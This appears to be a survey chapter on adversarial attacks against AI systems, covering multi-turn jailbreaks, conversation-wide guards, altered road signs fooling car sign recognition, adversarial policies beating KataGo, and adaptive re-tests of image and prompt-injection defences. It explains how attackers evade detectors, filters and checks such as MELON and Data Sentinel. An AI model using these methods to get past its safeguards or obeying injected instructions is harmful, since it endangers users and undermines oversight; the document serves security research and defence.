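Results differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked another user's password in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores to get a conference paper accepted, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 contests and against Claude in none.

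The experiment resembles PAIR more than Crescendo because the defender retains nothing between rounds. It shows how fast an attacker can learn from a service that handles every attempt as new, but it can't test whether a long conversation gradually weakens a model's resistance.

A smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues did let the defender remember the conversation, but not keep notes between conversations, where attackers can plant lasting instructions. With its instructions unchanged, the attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31 when the defender had no memory. With instructions rewritten for a continuing conversation, it succeeded in 8. Memory helped the defender overall, but 12 of the 14 contests in the first drop came from a single scenario, about extracting tasks from meeting notes. Results in the password scenario hardly changed.

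In Crescendo, by contrast, the conversation helps the attacker. One likely reason for the difference is that Crescendo deletes refused questions, which leaves the target with a friendly conversation containing no refusals. A full record would show a series of suspicious attempts. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) supports this explanation. In its attack, the attacker and the target keep different records of the conversation, and the program rejects any turn that brings the attacker no closer to the goal. With equal numbers of queries, this attack did better than earlier multi-turn methods on six models. Letting users edit the conversation therefore makes a system less secure, because an attacker can remove the evidence of earlier attempts.

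### Do turns add anything beyond more tries?

A ten-message conversation gives the attacker up to ten chances, so it should succeed more often than a single message even if the context has no effect. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the improvement to adapting the conversation as it goes. But five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), so on that comparison the conversation added nothing.

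This comparison is too harsh on AutoAdv, however, because the formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts when some requests are harder than others. PAIR succeeded 40.0% of the time per run on GPT-4, for which the formula gives 99% after ten runs, but the measured figure was 76%. Five fresh attempts by AutoAdv might also have fallen well short of 88%, so its conversations may have helped.

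In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attackers won 3 of 945 contests in the first round. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would win at most about 5% of contests, but the attackers won 11%. Three successes are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but Jain and colleagues also tested directly whether feedback helps. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't see them won none, with 15 attempts each. This is strong evidence that feedback helps, at least in those scenarios.

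The evidence on context is less complete. *MultiBreak* (2026) tried each harmful goal once with a single prompt and once with a conversation, and the conversations succeeded more often. But a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the conversations may have succeeded more often because they were better written. The experiment with the swear word avoids this problem but covers only one request.

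Attackers don't always need to react to the target's answers. *SEMA* (2026) reports that its attacker model, which plans the whole conversation in advance, had a higher success rate per attempt than the methods it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that attacks which write each message in response to the last answer did best. SEMA's attacker had special training, which may make up for its inability to react.

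Context and feedback therefore both seem to help attackers, but nobody has measured how much each contributes on current models. Measuring this would require giving the same attacker the same number of messages in one conversation as across separate ones.

### Defences that judge the whole conversation

The simplest defences add a reminder to every message. Russinovich and colleagues tested two such reminders on GPT-4. The reminders reduced Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks but made little difference on several others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that tells the model to distrust later additions when they contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70. The forged reviewer scores stopped working completely, but password leaks were as common as before. In a small test with 30 ordinary requests, the models gave helpful answers to 22 without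 the paragraph and 23 with it.

Each message in a multi-turn attack may look harmless, so a guard that reads the whole conversation should work better than one that checks messages individually. One such guard, the Neural Barrier Function, tracks how a dialogue develops and tries to stop it from becoming unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested it against their combined attack, which still succeeded on 84.1% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 81.1% of those to GPT-4o. In their main experiment, which used no guard, the rates were 88.7% and 84.3%.

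Stricter guards can block honest users. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a defence for models that carry out tasks with software tools. One component keeps a separate record of what the user wants, and another approves or rejects the model's actions. An untrained version stopped every attack in the original test, but it rejected nearly everything and completed none of the legitimate tasks. Attackers who wrote instructions aimed at both components still succeeded 37.5% of the time.

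*Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) proposes a system that detects attackers, misleads them and updates its rules as the attack develops. The researchers tested it on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with 5,200 hostile prompts. They measured how often attacks succeeded, how often the system deceived the attacker and how many resources the attacker used up, but none of these measures counts honest requests that the system wrongly refuses. Even a guard that is wrong only 1% of the time would interrupt about 18% of honest 20-message conversations if it checked after every message and its errors were independent.

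## Experiments on road signs, cameras and game-playing programs

In the experiments described so far, the target received exactly the pixels or words that the attacker had prepared. An attacker who alters a road sign has less control, because the model receives only a camera image of the sign, taken from wherever the car is.

### Why a change that works in a file can fail on a road

A computed change to an image file depends on exact pixel values. A printer reproduces the colours only approximately, and the camera then adds noise. Lighting changes the brightness, while distance and angle determine which part of the sign each pixel captures. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists these obstacles and two others. A very small change may be too faint for the camera to register, and the attacker can't alter the background,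 whereas attacks on image files usually change both the object and its background.

An early experiment showed that one-step changes can survive being printed and photographed with a phone. But *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports that the camera in that experiment faced the page almost squarely, and that software straightened and cropped each photograph. In later tests, such changes often stopped working after a minor shift in viewpoint.

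### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues solved this by including the distortions in the attacker's calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered image x' that maximises

average over t of [ log P(target | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness. P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label after the transformation. d measures how different the altered and original images look after both undergo the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

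Suppose a camera will see an object from only two angles, and ignore d for the moment. One change to the object gives the attacker's label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side. Another gives it 60% from both. The attacker picks the second change because its average log probability is higher, at −0.51 compared with −2.31. The logarithm heavily penalises any view in which the attack almost always fails.

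At each step, the attacker picks a new set of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and uses the average to update the image. Random alterations are also used to improve transfer, but these ones imitate the effects of a printer and a camera. For a solid object, the attacker changes the colours of its surface, and each transformation renders the object from a random viewpoint. For any given pose, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

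Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle and a baseball that would fool the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, whose parameters they had. They randomly chose the incorrect labels it should give, which were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Their calculation allowed for any rotation, for lighting between half and double the normal brightness, and for errors in the printed colours. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

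| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, but a larger simulation supports the result. With ten virtual objects and 20 target labels for each, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of views on average, although the rate was far lower for some of the 200 combinations. For flat images, the average was 96.4%.

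The attack is designed to withstand only the conditions included in the calculation, and covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change. For the turtle, the distance to the camera varied by only a fifth, while a car approaching a road sign covers a much larger range of distances.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. They thought that simulated distortions might miss some physical effects, so they also used real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. To deal with the other obstacles, they added to the formula a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce and a mask that limits the change to chosen parts of the sign. To place the mask, they first computed a change over the whole sign, using a method that concentrated it on the most sensitive areas. They then restricted the attack to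 those areas and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti or abstract art.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for mostly German signs. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier took the stop sign for a particular speed limit sign. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a phone from a moving car and classified every tenth frame.

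| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a subtly altered sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, so a car fooled from further away might still have recognised the sign, though very late.

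These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had access to the parameters of both classifiers, drove at no more than 20 miles per hour on a straight track, and cropped every image by hand to fit the sign. When they cropped the images partly at random instead, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one.

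The cropping matters because a car first has to find the sign in a whole street scene, using a detector that locates objects as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not work on the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO, a widely used detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts part of this dispute, proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, so that the attacker doesn't have to alter every object.

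The dispute was about research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The researchers had only black-box access, and they reported that their altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving. A result from one car is weak evidence about others on the market.

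### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands in the United States and recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They computed each attack on two surrogates. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

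Two of the 30 combinations worked on every run and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers to other research models. Both successes made the same car miss a stop sign. The original rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time, produced one of the two successes. Another attack had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

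Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how cars retain detected signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

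This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car detects the sign even once on the way, it remembers it, so the attack has to work the whole time. A fake sign, by contrast, has to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach has m moments at which the car could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability x. The success rates are then

hiding a real sign: xᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

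With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%, but a test that averages over video frames would give 50% for both. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to their own measurements on research models. With full access to the model, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success over a whole approach was only 6.6%. For the strongest of the three attacks, the figures were 87.1% of frames and 45.1% over a whole approach.

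The calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because it multiplies the probabilities as if the moments were independent. An attack that works from 20 metres will often work from 15 as well.

Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that missed a stop sign had it. The surrogates may have differed too much from the models in most of the cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why one car was so vulnerable, or why the attacks worked only on its stop sign detection.

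Their test may also underestimate the danger on a real road. For safety, they drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. That gave the car around 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with a few seconds in normal traffic. They also tested only attacks that hide signs, although their own analysis suggests that fake signs are easier. On research models, one paper's method for making fake signs had an estimated transfer success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for its hiding method.

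They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, since it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Written instructions in a scene

A vision-language model can read a sign as well as recognise its shape, so attackers can also target it with written instructions. If such a model steers a delivery robot, someone could put up a poster telling robots to turn round. This is prompt injection through a poster in the street instead of a web page.

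Researchers have recently begun to study such attacks. *CHAI* (2025) studies how to hijack the commands of embodied AI, meaning systems that control a robot, drone or vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Extended to Reality* (2026) extend prompt injection to physical and three-dimensional surroundings. Written instructions have an advantage over computed patterns because people design lettering to be readable from different distances and angles. But the tests on commercial cars suggest that a vehicle shouldn't be judged by its model alone. A robot might check the model's decision against a map or other sensors, or remember an earlier instruction, and any of these could change the result.

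### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

An attacker can also make a system fail without altering any object or file, by behaving in a way the system handles badly. Researchers call such behaviour an adversarial policy. The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. The more search steps, or visits, it uses per move, the better it plays. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

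The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its parameters, an arrangement they call grey-box access. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. They trained their adversary differently:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which learns nothing from the games.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
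3. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so that it finds ways to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Whenever it wins often enough, the researchers give it a harder opponent, first a later version of KataGo and eventually one that searches more.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games. It won on a technicality. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under computer Go scoring rules. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

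The researchers repeated the training against the corrected version and produced an adversary that used a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this cyclic adversary won.

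| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, early passing blocked | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, early passing blocked | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single data-centre graphics processor. This was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

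The adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a particular weakness in KataGo. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

People transferred the attack to other programs more successfully than the adversary did, probably because a person can understand the idea and adapt it, whereas the adversary still modelled its opponents as KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, and he beat Leela Zero set to 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

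### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

Go looks like a favourable case for a defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program plays far better than humans, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid losing a ring of stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each.

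KataGo's developers had already begun adversarial training, the simplest defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with the cyclic attack under way, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The old adversary stopped winning. But after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions that had received more adversarial training. They found new cyclic attacks and a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, which the rules forbid because it would repeat an earlier position.

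Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, alternating between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. When KataGo searched with at least 16 visits per move, it usually beat every adversary it had already trained against.

For their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't depend on small local filters. They did so because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their program plays at the level of top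 humans with 32,768 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more such positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
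| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries usually took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. The gift adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim, the last adversary in the nine-round series took 26%, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

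The vision transformer even lost 2.5% of games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design therefore can't be the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only meets an opponent with its own habits may never see a ring in danger and so never learn to judge one correctly.

The defences helped somewhat. The original adversary won 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits, while the separately trained adversary won only 4% against the nine-round version with the same number of visits, and training it further didn't help. But the last adversary in the series won 42% even when KataGo searched 16 times as much, so the 4% reflects the limits of one attack more than the strength of the defence. A developer who had tested only against known adversaries would have concluded that the problem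 was solved.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. They also suggest updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. All the adversaries here trained against opponents that did not change, which is realistic for a program that anyone can download but less realistic for an online service whose operator can watch the games.

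## Re-tests of published defences

Tseng and colleagues found the weaknesses in the defended Go programs only by training new adversaries against each one. Other researchers have re-tested published defences for classifiers and language models in much the same way, and most of these defences were far weaker than their developers had reported.

### Why a static test overstates a defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one created after the defence is complete, by an attacker who respects only the limits that the defence's developers stated. A static test uses attacks that existed before the defence.

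Suppose a filter stops 98 of 100 known prompt injections. A static test gives an attack success rate of 2%, because it averages over the whole list. An attacker who tries the list once finds the two injections that work and then sends only those, so nearly all later attempts succeed. The 2% may also be too low because developers often use known attacks to design or train their defences, which then do better on those attacks than on new ones.

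*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several prompt injection defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

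### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows how the developers trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters, and so has to develop the attack on a surrogate. The third has the detector's parameters.

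One defence was a digit classifier with an extra label for altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who had the classifier's parameters succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker who used a surrogate model instead still succeeded 98% of the time.

When the detector is a separate network, an attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner did this by merging them into a single classifier with one more label, "altered", whose score is

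(D + 1) · (highest score of any ordinary label)

D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags an input. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, "altered" scores 12 and is the merged classifier's answer. If D is −0.2, "altered" scores only 8, so the answer is the ordinary label. An attacker can therefore evade the detector by using a standard iterative attack to make the merged classifier choose an ordinary label, which succeeded on every digit.

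Other detectors had simpler problems. One relied on a statistical difference between original and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which the attack had made slightly brighter. There was no detectable difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Another detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as the one-step attack. Against the stronger attack Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of unaltered images.

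Adaptive attacks can be weak too. One detector runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checks whether the outputs agree. When Carlini and Wagner first tried the merging method on it, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They defeated it only after changing the loss function. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly strong defence.

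Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Their developers had assumed that altered images differ inherently from natural ones, but the differences they found came mostly from the particular attacks or images they tested.

### Hidden gradients and how attackers replace them

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of these defences claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences mainly hid the gradient. Papernot and colleagues had described this gradient masking, but here it followed from the design of the defence.

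Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences hide the gradient. Some process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. The rest use a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large.

Their answer to the first problem is a substitute gradient. Suppose the defence is a cleaning step g, which the system applies to the image before the classifier f sees it. Cleaning should leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the whole system normally to see what it does, but pretends that g changed nothing when calculating the gradient:

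gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

For example, suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.34 and 0.341 both become 0.3, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier's loss may still be rising at 0.3, so the attacker uses that slope in place of the true gradient and moves the pixel up in steps of 0.01. After two steps the pixel is 0.36, which g rounds to 0.4, so the classifier's input jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but over many steps the errors matter little.

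The method also works with a more complicated g if the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles it. The attacker should use the smooth function only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to run the system, their attack on one defence failed completely and their attack on another was many times less effective.

To attack defences that rely on randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, as in the attack that produced the 3D-printed turtle. One such defence resized each photograph by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its developers had said that an attack over many random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

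The table compares the accuracy that the developers of four defences had reported under attack with the accuracy in the re-test.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning with an image-generating network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

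Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences, seven of which hid gradients. They completely defeated six of those seven, but succeeded only 45% of the time against the other, which rebuilds each digit with a generative network. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not lower the reported accuracy of either. Adding a gradient-hiding defence to adversarial training could make a model easier to attack. A coarse encoding of the input, combined with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 80%. In the re-test this fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The developers had trained the combined defence against a weak attack.

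The paper also lists five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these signs would appear if the gradient attack worked as well as it should. Developers then began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that their defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences hide their gradients without showing any of the signs, so their absence is not proof. The paper that introduced the list had warned that it might not cover every case.

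### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Developers responded to these failures by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most then did no better than an undefended classifier. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

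Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered and attacked those.

The re-tests also checked whether raising the loss brought an attack closer to fooling the classifier. If the loss is badly chosen, an attacker may maximise it and still fail, and more steps or a better search won't help. For several detectors, the re-tests found a simple alternative, in which the attacker picks a natural photograph of another class and alters the original image until the network's internal values match those of the photograph. A detector that inspects these values then has little information to distinguish the altered image from a natural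 one.

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which did badly against the black-box part of AutoAttack. The defence keeps only the largest values at each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless. An attacker can instead measure the loss at many nearby points.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks published the same year, is consistent with that conclusion because Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test.

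### Language models that write the attacks

Where a fixed program cannot adapt to a defence, a language model might read the paper and write a suitable attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The model receives a paper describing a defence for image classifiers and the defence's code, and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 from a course, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

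A system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The system that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Including a published attack on a defence in the model's prompt didn't help much. The real code was messy and badly documented, so much of the difficulty may have been software engineering. These scores date from March 2025, and today's much stronger programming models would probably do better.

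While searching for test cases, Carlini and colleagues selected a varied set of 211 papers with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them running. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, so some defences may remain unbroken simply because other researchers cannot run them.

### Eight defences against prompt injection

Research on language models largely repeated the early history of image defences. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each of 100 cases, a tool returned material containing a hidden instruction, such as one to make a payment or pass on private data. Each agent ran on one of two small open models, Vicuna-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and the attackers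 had access to the parameters of both the agent and the defence.

The attackers used GCG to compute a string that makes the agent obey the hidden instruction. When there was a detector, they minimised two losses together:

α · (loss for controlling the agent) + (1 − α) · (loss for evading the detector)

α sets the balance between the two goals. One detector, a small model trained to recognise injections, caught 61% of the original attacks on either agent. It caught 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

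Two of the defences specifically targeted computed strings. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as most GCG strings. The attackers replaced GCG with a method that builds more natural text, and the filter then caught 1% of the attacks. The other defence rewords incoming text to scramble any computed string. The attackers added a second string that made the rewording program reproduce the first.

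Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time, whereas the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent. The original attacks contained no computed string, so part of the increase comes from GCG itself. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the defences made the agent more vulnerable. Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of using GCG from the effect of tailoring its strings to a defence. Against the rewording defence on this agent, strings computed for the undefended agent succeeded 8% of the time, and strings computed with the defence in mind succeeded 54% of the time.

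### Twelve defences in four groups

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations carried out the broadest re-test of language-model defences. They tested twelve defences, including Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. Their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

All their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to decide what to try next. They ran this cycle in four ways:

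- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an input, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers repeated this in many sessions and adjusted the model's parameters to favour whatever had worked.
- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts. A second model scores the new versions from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied collection of the best.
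- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers had more information than most outsiders would. GCG needs the target model's parameters. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the part of each paper that explains the defence, and its score depended on the probabilities the target assigned to particular words. Against filters, the search program received the filter's confidence as well as its verdict. The competitors could watch the target's reasoning and actions but were not told whether a defence was in place.

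Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text optimised against earlier attacks. The first two rely on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Successful attackers instead presented the hidden instruction as a step the model had to complete before doing that task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help. RPO's developers had assumed that the optimised text would also stop new attacks.

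Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on example attacks and rely on it to resist unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every test case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, often by imitating the format of the developer's instructions. The attacks used in training were fixed in advance or too weak, whereas Mądry and colleagues had kept computing new attacks against the network as it trained.

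The four filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) check text for signs of an attack, so they depend on malicious text looking different from ordinary text. An injection can be phrased as a routine office rule about deleting temporary files, and a filter that blocked every such sentence would also block a lot of legitimate email.

The last two defences use a hidden check. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. Its developers assumed that any text able to change the model's task would also disrupt this check. The attackers found text that passed the check and still made the target model classify messages as spam or normal when the user had asked it to classify them as positive or negative.

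MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON treats the material as containing an instruction. The search attack used no information about this design but still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design wrote injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

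The table shows results on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks such as handling e-mail and calendars. Success is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction. The static test uses a single standard injection. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Model | Static test | Search attack | Ordinary tasks |
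|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
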